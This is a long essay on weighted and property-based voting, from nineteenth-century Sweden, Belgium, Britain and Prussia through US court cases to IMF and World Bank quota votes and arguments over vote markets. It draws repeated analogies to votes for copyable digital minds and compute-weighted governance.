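Swedish local governments gave votes in proportion to taxable income, with no upper limit. In 54 municipalities, a single voter held a majority of the votes in 1871. These votes also affected national politics, because local representatives chose the members of the upper house of parliament.

Many economists would expect such a system to hold back schooling. A landowner with most of the votes would pay most of the cost of a school, and might lose labourers who could find better work once they could read. Lindgren, Pettersson-Lidbom and Tyrefors (2021), in *The causal effect of political power on the provision of public education*, tested whether school spending depended on which elite had the votes. They looked for a jump in spending where control passed between landowners and industrialists, and combined this with a comparison over time.

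In an earlier version of the study, Lindgren and colleagues report that spending was 90 to 120 per cent higher where non-farming interests held all the votes than where landowners had a majority. They found no detectable difference in spending between places where a few people owned the land and places where many did.

*Elites and the Expansion of Education in 19th-century Sweden* finds that, contrary to the expected pattern, municipalities run by local elites spent substantially more on primary schools than those with more equal votes. The result held when the study compared municipalities in the same district, and when it used the soil's suitability for farming to isolate the effect of landed elites.

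The two studies make different comparisons and disagree somewhat about landowners, but neither supports the prediction that schools are poorly funded when votes are concentrated. Lindgren and colleagues' result suggests that spending depended on whether schooling was useful to the people with the votes. That protects everyone else poorly, because they keep the benefit only while it suits the voters. A company with most of the compute votes might pay to educate the digital minds it employed, then stop once it could copy minds that were already trained.

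### Extra votes in Belgium and Britain

In 1893 Belgium gave every man aged 25 or over a vote in elections to its lower house. Some men received one or two more. According to the Sénat de Belgique's *1893 à 1918* (2019), a history published by the Belgian senate, the extra votes went to three groups:

- fathers aged at least 35 whose home was subject to at least five francs of personal tax, who received one;
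- men who owned real estate worth at least 2,000 francs, or had at least 100 francs a year in interest, who also received one;
- men with certain educational qualifications, who received up to two.

Nobody could have more than three votes. The reform expanded the electorate from about 2 per cent of the population to 21 per cent, but gave some voters more votes than others. It was a compromise between conservative Catholics and Liberals, who would not accept one vote for every man, and the workers' movement, which refused to be excluded.

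At the first election, in 1894, the Catholic party won 68 per cent of the seats with 53 per cent of the votes. Most of that gap came from a rule that gave every seat in a district to the party with a majority there. After Belgium adopted proportional representation in 1899, the Catholics still won 57 per cent of the seats with 48 per cent of the votes. Officials counted all the ballots together, so it is hard to say how much the extra votes helped the Catholics.

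The socialist leader Émile Vandervelde tried to show the effect of plural voting in the Chambre des Représentants' *Proposition de revision de l'article 47 de la Constitution*, an 1899 proposal to end the system. In Nivelles in 1896, the Catholics had beaten the Socialists by about 29,600 votes to 29,000. He argued that a minority of voters had probably won, because Catholic voters were more likely to have extra votes. He also accused rural officials of giving their friends extra votes by crediting them with property they did not own, which was easier than inventing voters.

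Vandervelde's figures also show that the extra votes did not simply favour the rich. Anderlecht, a working-class suburb of Brussels, had 35 extra votes for every 100 voters, compared with 90 in the rural canton of Vilvorde. Around Charleroi, a mining and steel district, most heads of families had at least two votes, so the result was nearly the same as with one vote each. The main losers were workers in large cities who lived in rented rooms and had no household of their own.

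In Britain, a man used to be able to vote in every constituency where he had enough property, and before the First World War perhaps half a million men had more than one vote. From 1918 the limit was two votes, with the second coming from either business premises in another constituency or a university degree. Graduates elected their own members of parliament, who held 12 of the 640 seats in 1945. A Labour government abolished both kinds of extra vote in 1948.

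Because both countries gave the extra votes to persons, their systems would have rewarded copying just as a headcount rule does.

### A stake in the country

Defenders of property franchises usually argued that votes should go to people with a stake in the country. Henry Ireton, a general in the parliamentary army that had won the English Civil War, made this argument in October 1647, when officers and soldiers debated a new constitution at Putney, near London. County voters then needed freehold land worth 40 shillings a year, and radicals wanted to extend the vote to many more men.

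Ireton would have limited the vote to those with "a permanent fixed interest in this kingdom", meaning landowners and members of trading corporations. He argued that a man who owned only what he could carry might leave the next day and escape the effects of a bad law. In his view such a man, like a foreigner living in England, had to obey the law but had no claim to make it. Ireton also asked why, if every man had a natural right to vote, he did not have a natural right to his neighbour's land. He feared that if most voters owned nothing, they could vote to take other people's property.

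Colonel Thomas Rainsborough answered that "the poorest he that is in England hath a life to live". He concluded that a man was not bound by a government he had no voice in setting up. He thought the commandment against stealing already protected property, so a restricted franchise was not needed to protect it. He also asked what the soldiers had fought for if the result was to put themselves under the power of rich men. Ireton replied that they had fought to be ruled by law instead of by one man's will, and that they had this benefit without a vote.

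Ireton's point about leaving has some force, since a person who can escape a decision has less reason to make it carefully. But owning land is not the same as being unable to leave. A landowner could sell and leave, while a labourer might have no money for the journey. A digital mind that rents its hardware owns no fixed property, but a law that cut off its power could end its life.

The argument also does not lead to weighted votes. Ireton defended a minimum property requirement, and a man with 40 shillings' worth of land had the same county vote as one with a thousand times as much. A defender of proportional weights must also claim that a person's stake grows in proportion to their wealth. That is plausible for a land tax, but not for a law on criminal punishment or military service.

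The best argument for proportional weights is that people who pay more tax bear more of the cost of public decisions. Dawson thought the three-class system undemocratic but conceded that it might be less unfair in practice than in theory, because the rich paid most local taxes. The system stopped the many small taxpayers from committing a town to large projects at other people's expense. If the large taxpayers voted for such projects, they would bear most of the cost themselves.

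This is close to the argument that shareholders should vote because they gain or lose what is left over. One weakness is that the Prussian classes counted only direct taxes, while workers also paid taxes on the goods they bought. Another is that a decision not to spend can also do harm. If a council refuses to build sewers, the families who fall ill may be those who pay the least tax.

Military service gives people a stake that does not depend on wealth. Prussia conscripted men who had almost no voting weight, and a poor conscript risked as much as a rich one. Being subject to the law is a broader ground for having a vote, because it covers people who neither fight nor pay tax, and Rainsborough based his argument on it. This ground also brings back the problem of copying, since each copy of a digital mind has a life to live and laws to obey.

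### Mill's votes for education

John Stuart Mill wanted unequal votes for a different reason. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he argued that almost every adult, including women, should have a vote, because people a government can ignore are likely to suffer. He would have excluded those who could not read, write and do simple arithmetic, those who paid no tax, and those who received poor relief. But he did not think everyone's opinion was equally valuable, so he proposed extra votes for the better educated.

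Mill rejected property as the test for extra votes. He thought wealth was some evidence of ability but owed far more to accident than to merit, and that people would always resent a political privilege based on it. He preferred evidence of education, such as a degree or an examination open to anyone. Until such evidence was widely available, he thought a person's occupation could serve as a guide. In an 1859 essay, he had suggested a scale that gave an unskilled labourer one vote, a skilled labourer two, a foreman three, and a lawyer or doctor five or six.

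He attached two conditions. The poorest person must be able to earn extra votes by proving their ability, and the educated must never have enough votes to pass laws in their own interest against everyone else's. The second condition is hard to meet without knowing how many people will qualify. By including it, he also conceded that educated voters may be as selfish as others, which weakens the case for trusting them with more votes.

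Allocating votes by occupation would also have reproduced much of the inequality that Mill disliked, because few poor families in 1859 could afford to train a lawyer. His conditions would work even less well with digital minds. A hundred copies of one lawyer would all pass the examination, and Mill's 1859 scale would give each copy at least five votes, or at least 500 in total. Copying a mind uses up compute but not competence, so votes based on competence multiply faster than votes counted by head.

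### Strikes, wars and party interests

Prussia adopted equal votes 271 years after Rainsborough made his argument, so arguments alone can't explain the timing. People with extra voting weight had enough votes to block reform, and they usually gave up that weight only under pressure.

Some governments introduced weighted votes to stop the growth of the labour movement. According to Dawson, Leipzig and other Saxon towns adopted Prussia's three-class voting system because they saw no other way to keep workers from winning control of their councils. German Liberals accepted equal votes in national elections but were unwilling to extend them to town elections, where the three-class system often helped them.

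In Belgium, a general strike preceded the compromise of 1893. Even some conservatives doubted that it would last, and the Catholic politician Charles Woeste warned that workers with a third as many votes as a bourgeois voter would use every election to demand another reform. During strikes and demonstrations in 1902, two people died at Houdeng-Aimeries, three in Brussels and six in Leuven, where the civic guard fired on the crowd. Parliament still refused to change the constitution. In April 1913 about 350,000 workers struck again. Leading Liberals, including the financier Émile Francqui, helped pay for this strike because they thought plural voting kept the Catholics in power, according to Wikiwand's *Belgian general strike of 1913*.

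The First World War ended plural voting in Belgium. On 22 November 1918 King Albert told parliament that equality in suffering and endurance had created equal rights. The Sénat de Belgique's *1918* (2019) also describes a practical obstacle to keeping plural voting. The war had killed or displaced many voters and destroyed local records. Some men with two or three votes had lost their property, while others had grown rich, not always legally. Officials estimated that they would need 17 months to organise an election with plural votes.

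The government therefore asked parliament to introduce equal votes for men by an ordinary law, although the constitution still required plural voting. Parliament passed the law in the spring of 1919 and amended the constitution in 1921. A register of compute could fail in the same way if a war or a large cyberattack destroyed data centres just before an election.

In Prussia, the king promised during the war to end three-class voting, but the lower house elected under that system rejected equal votes in 1918. The revolution that November removed the king, and the new government proclaimed equal votes for men and women on 12 November. Sweden had limited local voters to 40 votes each in 1909. It agreed to abolish weighted votes at the end of 1918, when its conservatives feared the German revolution would spread.

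British reform owed more to party interest. Liberals believed that most men with several votes were Conservatives, and in 1906 the House of Lords, where Conservatives had a large majority, rejected a Liberal bill to limit each man to one vote. The 1948 reform also suited the party in power when it passed.

Workers and soldiers could force reform because the state and employers needed them. Digital minds with little voting weight would have this leverage only if their work was hard to replace. An owner who could pause a mind that went on strike and run an obedient copy on the same hardware would have little reason to bargain.

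### People and acres in American law

American courts have largely rejected property votes in general elections, but still allow them in some special districts. In *Reynolds v. Sims* (1964), the Supreme Court considered Alabama's legislature, where some senate districts had about 41 times as many people as others. The court ruled that both houses of a state legislature must have districts of roughly equal population. Chief Justice Earl Warren wrote that legislators "represent people, not trees or acres".

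Two years later, in *Harper v. Virginia State Board of Elections*, the court struck down a $1.50 tax that Virginians had to pay to vote in state elections. It held that wealth has no bearing on a person's ability to take part in elections. The case concerned a minimum payment, not weighted votes, but its reasoning applies even more strongly to a rule that gives people more votes for paying more.

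*Kramer v. Union Free School District* (1969) directly addressed the argument that only people with a stake in an election should vote in it. New York let people vote in some school district elections only if they owned or leased taxable property in the district, were married to someone who did, or had children in its schools. Morris Kramer, an unmarried stockbroker who lived with his parents, could not vote in them.

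The court said that when a state gives some adult residents the vote and denies it to others, the exclusion must be necessary for a compelling purpose. It held that New York's test was too crude to meet that standard. The test excluded Kramer, who paid taxes and had an interest in local schools, but would admit a childless tenant who had no interest in them and paid no taxes. The court did not decide whether a state may limit such an election to those most interested in it.

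In *Salyer Land Co. v. Tulare Lake Basin Water Storage District* (1973) the court nevertheless upheld voting by land value. The district stored and distributed water for 193,000 acres of Californian farmland. Only landowners could vote for its board, and they had one vote for every $100 of assessed land value. Four companies farmed almost 85 per cent of the land, and one of them, J. G. Boswell, had 37,825 votes, enough to elect most of the board. The district had only 77 residents, most of whom worked for the four companies.

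The majority treated this election differently for two main reasons. The district had a narrow purpose and provided no schools, roads, police or other general services. Its activities also disproportionately affected landowners, who paid for its projects according to how much their land benefited.

Justice William Douglas, dissenting, described a flood in 1969. The board could have diverted water to another lake bed, but Boswell had a lease to farm there, and the board voted 6 to 4 to shelve the plan. The water rose to more than 15 feet above the home of a resident who had no vote. A water district's decisions can harm people who own no land, even if only landowners pay its charges.

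*Ball v. James* (1981) extended the exception. The Salt River district in Arizona allocated votes by acreage. It delivered water, but most of its revenue came from selling electricity to hundreds of thousands of people, including much of Phoenix. The court upheld the system by five votes to four. The district could not pass laws governing residents' conduct or levy general property taxes, and the majority compared its electricity users to the customers of a business. The dissenters replied that a public body supplying power and water to a large city affected far more people than just its landowners.

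Under these cases, votes weighted by ownership are easiest to defend in a body that has one task, charges its costs to the owners and leaves everyone else able to vote in the governments above it. A jointly owned data centre might meet these conditions, but only if the minds living on its machines counted merely as customers, like Salt River's electricity users.

### Businesses that still vote

The City of London, the capital's financial district, still lets businesses appoint some of their workers as voters in local elections. These appointees outnumber the voters who live in the City. A firm with up to nine workers may appoint one voter, and a firm with ten to fifty may appoint one for every five. Larger firms may appoint ten, plus one for every fifty workers beyond the first fifty.

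This scale gives small firms more weight per worker, as Hamilton's did for small shareholders, so it rewards firms for splitting up. A firm with 500 workers may appoint 19 voters, while ten firms with 50 workers each may appoint 100 in total. The City can limit this by checking that each firm occupies premises there. But if digital minds counted as workers, a firm could also gain appointees by running more copies of them.

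Companies that own or occupy property in the City of Melbourne must appoint two voters for council elections. Sydney had a similar rule from 2014 until the state government repealed it in 2023. In Hong Kong, business and professional groups elect 30 of the 90 members of the legislature, and in some of these groups, companies and associations hold the votes.

Some towns in Delaware let companies vote if they own property there. In Newark's 2018 referendum on borrowing, one property manager cast 31 votes, one for each company he controlled. The town had given every owner one vote, however much property they had, and it later closed the loophole. If votes had been allocated by the total value of his property, registering 31 companies would have gained him no extra votes.

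## Quota-weighted voting in the IMF and World Bank

Weighted votes have almost disappeared from public elections, but governments still use them among themselves. In 1944, at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, they founded the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries that run short of foreign currency, and the World Bank, which lends for development. In both, a member's votes depend mainly on the size of its economy and on what it pays in. Both institutions review these weights regularly, but any change needs approval from the members who hold votes under the existing weights.

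### Basic votes and quota votes

Each IMF member pays a *quota* into the Fund, stated in special drawing rights (SDRs), the IMF's unit of account. Every member has the same number of *basic votes*, currently 1,452, plus one vote for each SDR 100,000 of its quota. The table's figure for the American quota comes from the IMF, and its figures for Ethiopia come from Yaregal (2026), in *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November*.

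| | United States | Ethiopia |
|---|---|---|
| Quota, in millions of SDRs | 82,994.2 | 300.7 |
| Votes for quota | 829,942 | 3,007 |
| Basic votes | 1,452 | 1,452 |
| Total votes | 831,394 | 4,459 |
| Share of all quotas | 17.4% | 0.06% |
| Share of all votes | 16.5% | 0.09% |

Basic votes make up a third of Ethiopia's votes but less than 0.2 per cent of the United States' votes. Colodenco, Asef Horno and Zucker-Marques (2025), in *A Challenging Imperative*, put basic votes at 11.3 per cent of all votes when the IMF began and about 16 per cent in the late 1950s, after many new members had joined. Governments then kept raising quotas but left basic votes at 250 per member, and by 2008 the basic share had fallen to 2 per cent. A reform agreed that year raised the share to 5.502 per cent and fixed it there.

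Because the basic share is fixed, a new member takes basic votes from the others instead of adding to the total. Each member had 1,459 basic votes before Liechtenstein joined in 2024. The fixed share also limits how much voting power a country could gain by splitting into several members. If the 50 American states joined separately and divided the present US quota among them, their combined vote would rise only from 16.5 to 17.6 per cent.

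Quotas also limit how much a member can normally borrow and determine its share of any new special drawing rights (SDRs), which members can exchange for hard currency. When the IMF issued SDRs worth $650 billion in 2021, the United States received about $113 billion and Ethiopia about $0.4 billion.

### The quota formula

Members agreed on the current formula in 2008. It produces a *calculated quota share* for each country:

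calculated share = (0.5 × GDP + 0.3 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^0.95

Each variable is the country's percentage of the world total:

- GDP is output averaged over three years;
- openness is the sum of payments to and from other countries, such as those for trade, averaged over five years;
- variability measures how much a country's foreign receipts and capital flows fluctuate, as a sign that it may need to borrow;
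- reserves are official holdings of foreign currency, gold and similar assets.

A country with 10 per cent of world GDP, 8 per cent of openness, 6 per cent of variability and 20 per cent of reserves would score 5 + 2.4 + 0.9 + 1, or 9.3. The IMF then raises each score to the power of 0.95, the *compression factor*, and rescales the results so that they add up to 100. Compression narrows the gap between large and small members, so a country whose score is 400 times another's has a calculated share only about 296 times as large.

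Under any such compression, a country would gain by splitting, as it would under square-root weights. Two equal halves would together score 3.5 per cent more than the whole, before rescaling. Openness adds to the gain, because trade between the halves would become foreign trade. It already includes payments between France and Germany but not those between Texas and California. Colodenco and colleagues argue that openness favours rich countries by counting cross-border flows twice. The formula would raise Luxembourg's quota share by 0.41 percentage points and India's by 0.89, although India has about 2,000 times as many people.

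### Market prices or purchasing power

GDP has half the weight in the formula, which blends two measures of it. Sixty per cent of the blend is GDP converted into dollars at market exchange rates. The other 40 per cent is GDP at *purchasing power parity* (PPP), which adjusts for the lower price of things like haircuts and bus rides in poor countries. Colodenco and colleagues find that PPP gives a higher figure for 142 of 190 members.

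The next table uses rounded figures for 2024. The last three columns show how many points each of three GDP measures would add to a country's score before compression.

| | Share of world GDP, market | Share of world GDP, PPP | Points if all market | Points with present blend | Points if all PPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 26% | 15% | 13.0 | 10.8 | 7.5 |
| China | 17% | 19% | 8.5 | 8.9 | 9.5 |
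| India | 3.5% | 8% | 1.8 | 2.7 | 4.0 |

Switching from market prices to PPP would more than double India's points and lower the United States' by 5.5, without changing what either country produces. Market GDP is a better guide to how much internationally usable currency a country can supply, which matters because the IMF lends that currency. PPP GDP is better for comparing what economies produce, and it fluctuates less when exchange rates move.

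Governments can also choose a formula for the result it gives. Raymond Mikesell, an economist at the US Treasury, later recalled that in 1943 his superior, Harry Dexter White, told him roughly what quotas the main allies should have and asked for a formula that would produce them. Colodenco and colleagues take a similar approach. They recommend giving GDP more weight, but consider only formulas that leave the United States and the euro area with a veto and do not give China one, because they think no others could pass.

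### The 85 per cent rule

Most IMF decisions need only a simple majority, and the Executive Board, which runs the Fund day to day, usually acts by consensus. A change in quotas needs 85 per cent of all votes. An amendment to the Fund's founding treaty needs the same majority and the approval of three fifths of the members.

The other 190 members together have 83.5 per cent of the votes, so none of these changes can pass without the United States. The euro area and Britain can also block them if they vote together. Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa together have 14.8 per cent of quotas, just short of a veto.

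World Bank members once needed 80 per cent of the votes to amend the Bank's treaty. When the United States was about to fall below 20 per cent of the votes in the 1980s, members raised the requirement to 85 per cent to protect the American veto.

### Voting weight and voting power

A veto lets a country stop a proposal but not pass one. Leech (2002), in *Voting Power in the Governance of the International Monetary Fund*, measured members' power to do each, using the IMF's votes in 1999. Under simple majority rule, the United States had considerably more power on the Banzhaf index than its 17 per cent of the votes, because no other member had half as many votes and the others seldom all vote the same way. An approximate calculation with current votes gives the United States about 24 per cent of the power, against 16.5 per cent of the votes.

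Under the 85 per cent rule, the United States had a smaller share of the power than of the votes. The power index counts how often a member's vote changes the result, and a proposal that needs 85 per cent usually fails whatever the United States does, because many different groups can block it. Leech therefore also measured the power to prevent action separately from the power to initiate it. With an 85 per cent threshold, American power amounted to little more than a veto, and the IMF as a whole could hardly act. Leech recommended simple majorities for all decisions, with weights chosen to give each member the intended power.

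These results describe the voting rules rather than actual politics. The index treats each country as equally likely to vote yes or no, independently of the others. In practice, European governments often coordinate their positions, and a country that needs a loan may avoid opposing its largest lenders.

In later work on both institutions, Dennis Leech and Robert Leech also studied the executive boards. Some large members have their own director, but most countries belong to a group whose director must cast all the group's votes together. A country with 60 of its group's 100 votes can choose the director and so control all 100. Leech and Leech found that the grouping increased the power of Belgium and the Netherlands, each of which had by far the most votes in its group.

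### Shares in the World Bank

The World Bank's main lending arm, the International Bank for Reconstruction and Development (IBRD), resembles a company more closely than the IMF does. Members buy shares, and each share carries one vote. Basic votes, which are divided equally among members, make up 5.55 per cent of the total.

The Bank also uses a formula to judge whether members' shares match their positions. It gives 80 per cent of the weight to GDP and 20 per cent to contributions to the International Development Association (IDA), the Bank's fund for the poorest countries. A government can therefore strengthen its claim to votes by contributing more to IDA. The Bretton Woods Project, which campaigns for reform of both institutions, objects in *The World Bank shareholding review* (2025) that the formula keeps most of the power with rich countries.

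A selective issue of new shares needs 75 per cent of the votes, and an increase in basic votes needs 85 per cent. The United States has about 16 per cent, so it can block an increase in basic votes on its own, but it needs allies with roughly another 9 per cent to block a selective share issue.

The Development Committee's *Report to Governors at the Spring Meetings on the 2025 Shareholding Review* (2026) finds that 45 countries have fewer shares than the formula would give them and 144 have more. Many of those with more are small countries, so applying the formula strictly would take votes from members that already have very few. The 25 low-income countries together have 2 per cent of the votes, and the Bank's principles protect the smallest poor members from losing any.

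### One state, one vote

Each of the 193 members of the United Nations General Assembly has one vote, a rule usually justified by sovereign equality, the UN Charter's principle that all states have the same legal standing. The usual argument for weighting votes at the IMF and World Bank is that it maintains creditors' confidence. Governments that supply most of the money would probably supply less if borrowers could outvote them on loan terms. If the aim were to treat people equally, each country's votes would be proportional to its population.

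| | Population | IMF votes per million people | General Assembly votes per million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 343 million | 2,424 | 0.003 |
| Ethiopia | about 135 million | about 33 | about 0.007 |
| Marshall Islands | about 40,000 | about 37,500 | about 25 |

An American has about 73 times as much voting weight in the IMF as an Ethiopian, while an Ethiopian has about two and a half times as much as an American in the General Assembly. A Marshall Islander has far more than either in both bodies. In the IMF this is entirely due to basic votes, which make up about 1,450 of the country's 1,500 votes. Giving each state an equal vote can therefore be as unequal per person as basing votes on wealth.

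Canada and the United States together have 943,085 IMF votes, while Africa's 54 members have 326,033, according to Tricontinental, a research institute that campaigns for developing countries. In the UN General Assembly, where each country has one vote, the African countries have 54 votes to Canada and the United States' two.

Giving each country one vote rewards splitting a country up much more than the IMF's system does. If the fifty American states were separate members of the UN General Assembly, they would have 21 per cent of the votes, compared with 0.5 per cent for the United States now. The Soviet Union gained a small advantage this way in 1945, when Ukraine and Byelorussia received seats although Moscow controlled how they voted. Existing members limit such gains by deciding whom to admit.

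Large countries tolerate equal votes in the UN General Assembly partly because most of its resolutions are only recommendations, but its budget decisions are binding. In 1985 the US Congress voted to withhold part of the American contribution unless members adopted weighted voting on budget matters. The General Assembly kept equal votes but agreed in 1986 to seek consensus on the budget, which gave large contributors more influence.

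The argument from creditors' confidence resembles the case for shareholder voting, since lenders lose money if loans fail. But borrowers also have a great deal at stake, because the IMF may require them to cut spending or raise taxes. The countries most likely to face such conditions have few votes in setting them.

### Five years to carry out the 2010 reform

The IMF must review quotas at least every five years. In 2006 it gave China, Korea, Mexico and Turkey special increases because their quotas had fallen furthest behind the size of their economies. In December 2010 its governors approved a larger reform, which raised total quotas from SDR 238.5 billion to about SDR 477 billion and China's share from 4.0 to 6.4 per cent.

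The quota increases could take effect only with an amendment that changed how members choose the Executive Board. The amendment needed 85 per cent of the votes, and the US Congress did not approve it until December 2015. The IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2016) reports that only 21 members had not consented to their own increases by mid-December. The amendment entered into force on 26 January 2016.

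By then the new weights were already out of date, because China's share of world output at market prices had risen from about 9 to about 15 per cent since 2010. China had also led the creation of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which opened the same month. China has about 26 per cent of the votes there, enough to block decisions that need a three-quarters majority. Members with too little weight in one institution can sometimes create another, but low-income countries don't have the money to do so.

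### An equal increase for everyone

The 16th General Review of Quotas ended in December 2023 with a 50 per cent increase in every member's quota. An equal proportional increase gives the IMF more money of its own to lend but leaves each member's share of total quotas unchanged. Colodenco and colleagues cite an estimate that such increases have made up 70 per cent of past quota growth.

The IMF could instead have distributed the new quotas by formula. The last column of the next table shows what would have happened if it had done so without reducing any existing quota.

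| | Actual share of quotas | Calculated share | Share if the 50% increase had followed the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 17.4% | 14.8% | 16.5% |
| Euro area and Britain | 26.5% | 22.1% | 25.0% |
| Japan | 6.5% | 4.3% | 5.8% |
| China | 6.4% | 14.6% | 9.1% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 3.5% | 2.7% | 3.3% |

The United States would have kept its veto, with about 15.7 per cent of the votes. If all quotas moved to their calculated shares at once, it would have 14 per cent and lose the veto. Fear of losing the veto immediately therefore does not explain the equal increase, although a few more reviews on the same lines could have led to that loss. *Governance Reforms of the Bretton Woods Institutions* (Nordquist and Christoph, 2024) identifies American and Japanese reluctance to give China a much larger role as a main obstacle.

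Sub-Saharan Africa would also have lost voting weight. The formula gives developing countries as a group 8 points more than they have now, but China alone gains 8.2. Using a formula to correct an outdated distribution can hurt the poorest members because their economies have grown more slowly.

Even the equal increase has yet to take effect. It needs the consent of members with 85 per cent of quotas. By 29 October 2025, 132 members with 72.78 per cent had consented, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025). The United States, which holds 17.4 per cent, had not. Its consent would have been enough to reach the threshold, which the other members cannot reach without it.

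The cost of the increase does not explain the delay. Lawder of Reuters reported in April 2026 that it would need no budget outlay, because most of the money would come from an existing American credit line to the IMF. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent supports approval, but the Executive Board had to extend the deadline again, to 15 November 2026. *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026) reports that Bessent was still working to get Congress's consent a month before that date.

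### The realignment talks in 2026

The 2023 agreement also called for proposals on redistributing quota shares, including a new formula, by June 2025. Members postponed this work to spring 2026 (Bretton Woods Project, *IMFC Chair statement analysis Spring Meetings 2025*, 2025). In April 2026 they endorsed principles instead of a formula. Under these principles, set out in Aljadaan's *Chair's Statement Fifty-Third Meeting of the IMFC*, quota shares should better reflect members' positions in the world economy, and the poorest members should keep theirs. But reform should be gradual and "widely acceptable", and no review should change any member's share excessively.

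The last condition favours countries with too much weight. If each review could change a country's share by at most one percentage point, China would need nine reviews to gain the 8.2 points that the current formula implies. At one review every five years, that would take more than 40 years. An IMF staff paper had already discussed such limits in 2018 as a way to reassure members who stood to lose.

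The next quota review, the 17th, cannot conclude until Congress approves the resources agreed in the 16th, according to Bretton Woods Project's *Spring Meetings 2026 wrap up* (2026). In April, Bessent added two American conditions in *Secretary Bessent IMFC-DC Statement*: any redistribution must use a new formula, and the case for future reviews must rest on whether the IMF needs more resources. Bessent said in October that the IMF had enough. Such a finding could end a review before redistribution begins, because the Fund usually changes shares by distributing new quotas.

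Developing countries also disagree with one another. The Rio Times' *Ethiopia May Gain Voice in IMF Quota Reform* (2026) reported on 20 October that the IMF was exploring a formula that could increase Ethiopia's share. The G-24, a group of developing countries, wanted protection for small members. Giving GDP more weight would help China and India, while adding basic votes would help most small countries but reduce China's share.

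### The World Bank review that changed no votes

The World Bank's experience is similar. Its 2010 review shifted votes towards developing countries, and a capital increase in 2018 changed shares again. The Development Committee's *2025 Shareholding Review* (2025) notes that the 2020 review changed nothing. The 2025 review also ended without change in April 2026, although everyone accepted that the shares did not match the formula.

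Officials had tested 17 options. One would have raised basic votes from 5.55 to 8 per cent of the total, increasing the low-income countries' combined share only from 2 to about 2.3 per cent. Even that option lacked the required 85 per cent support, and proposals for new shares could not reach 75 per cent support. Members did agree to train board officials, set up a working group on low-income countries and, once there was money, expand a secondment programme for borrowing countries' officials from 30 to 35 places. The next review is due in 2030.

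### Who gains when talks fail

In both institutions the old weights remain if members cannot agree, so members who would lose from new weights can wait. The Brazilian economist Paulo Nogueira Batista, whom Colodenco and colleagues quote, says that "veto power is used to protect veto power". A commitment to renegotiate fixed country votes in an AGI project would have the same weakness unless failed talks had consequences. Forethought's proposal has an expiry date, after which even the largest holders would lose their votes. This gives them a reason to negotiate if they still need the project by then.

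An alternative is to make revision automatic. After the 1920 census, the US House of Representatives failed to redistribute its seats among the states, largely because members from rural areas stood to lose. A 1929 law provided for redistribution after each later census unless Congress decided otherwise, so a failure to agree no longer preserved the old distribution.

The IMF could recalculate quota shares every five years, but the United States would first have to accept a rule that might end its veto. Founders of a compute-weighted voting system would find such a rule easier to adopt at the start, before they knew whose share would shrink.

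## Trading shares and buying votes

IMF members cannot sell their votes to one another. But people who received voting shares might want to sell theirs, and a split-proof rule would not stop them.

### Income, asset and vote

Suppose each of the 100 people in the example community has an account worth 240,000 that pays 1,000 a month and carries one vote. A holder who needs cash could sell the next year's payments for about 11,700 and keep the account and the vote. They could sell the whole account, which would give the buyer two votes. Or they could sell only the vote and keep drawing 1,000 a month, as long as whoever controls the votes doesn't change the payments.

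A holder could also pledge the account as security for a loan. If the holder cannot repay, the lender takes the account and its vote. Many borrowers may default at once in a recession, so votes would pass to lenders just when poor people most needed a say in policy.

Ownership can become concentrated even when everyone starts with an equal share. Suppose ten of the 100 people have savings and the other 90 have none. Each year, among those without savings who still have an account, one in twenty faces an emergency and sells it to one of the ten.

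| Years since the start | Accounts still with the 90 | Accounts held by the ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 |
| 12 | 49 | 51 |
| 20 | 32 | 68 |
| 30 | 19 | 81 |

The ten have a majority of the votes after 12 years and two thirds after 20, although every seller needed the money and received a fair price. If people could sell votes separately from shares, control could change hands much faster, because sellers would keep the income from their shares.

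### Arguments for a market

The philosopher Christopher Freiman summarises the case for legal vote sales in *Vote Markets*, a post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians. A sale takes place only if both sides expect to gain. The state already lets people vote selfishly or foolishly, so it should arguably let them sell their votes too. A market could also reflect how strongly people feel. If 51 per cent of voters slightly prefer one candidate and 49 per cent strongly prefer the other, the minority could buy enough votes to win, which may be the better result.

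Freiman's last argument is that vote buying resembles practices the law permits. A candidate may promise a district subsidies worth $1,000 to each voter, so Freiman asks why the candidate may not offer the $1,000 directly. Legislators also trade support for one another's bills. Joseph Bowen argues on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog that swapping votes differs from selling them because swaps do not turn wealth into political power or exploit people who need money.

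Jason Brennan defends vote selling more narrowly. *Effective Vote Markets and the Tyranny of Wealth* (Archer, Engelen and Ivanković 2017) reports that he accepts vote buying if the buyer uses the votes for the common good. *Impartiality and Democracy* calls his position modest because it sets strict conditions. His position might excuse someone who takes money to vote for a good policy, but it does not support an open market in which nobody checks what buyers want.

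The argument from freedom also has a weakness, because being allowed to sell something can expose people to pressure to sell it. If votes were for sale, a company that hosted digital minds could demand their votes as part of the rent. A mind that could not legally transfer its vote would have a reason to refuse. *Autonomy, Vote Buying, and Constraining Options* likewise argues that Freiman's appeal to autonomy fails.

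### Wealth and the pressure to sell

In a 1970 essay, the economist James Tobin accepted that selling a vote can benefit both buyer and seller, but thought the legitimacy of politics depended on forbidding it. As Dimand (2003) explains in *On Limiting the Domain of Inequality*, Tobin wanted to give cash to the poor and also distribute essential goods equally, outside the market. The compute a digital mind needs to keep running would be an essential good, so Tobin's reasoning would support a ban on selling that part of a compute grant as well as votes.

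Debra Satz objects that the poor would be much more likely than the rich to sell their votes, so a market in votes would give the rich disproportionate power. Michael Sandel adds that treating a vote as merchandise corrupts it, because citizens should use their votes for the common good. Freiman replies to Sandel that the same principle would justify taking the vote from people who fail an exam in economics and politics. That does not follow, since the law forbids jurors to sell their verdicts but does not test how well they understand the case.

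Freiman replies to Satz that the state could limit how much anyone spends on votes or how many they buy, just as it can limit campaign spending. In *Against Vote Markets*, Archer and Wilson (2014) point out that the ban on vote sales may be one of the rules that limit the influence of wealth. Similarly, someone who wants to repeal gun controls cannot assume that the remaining laws will prevent violence equally well. They also argue that giving everyone the same sum to spend on votes would not help enough, because a poor person would still feel more pressure to sell. And while societies may tolerate some unequal influence through the media to protect free speech, vote sales protect no comparable value.

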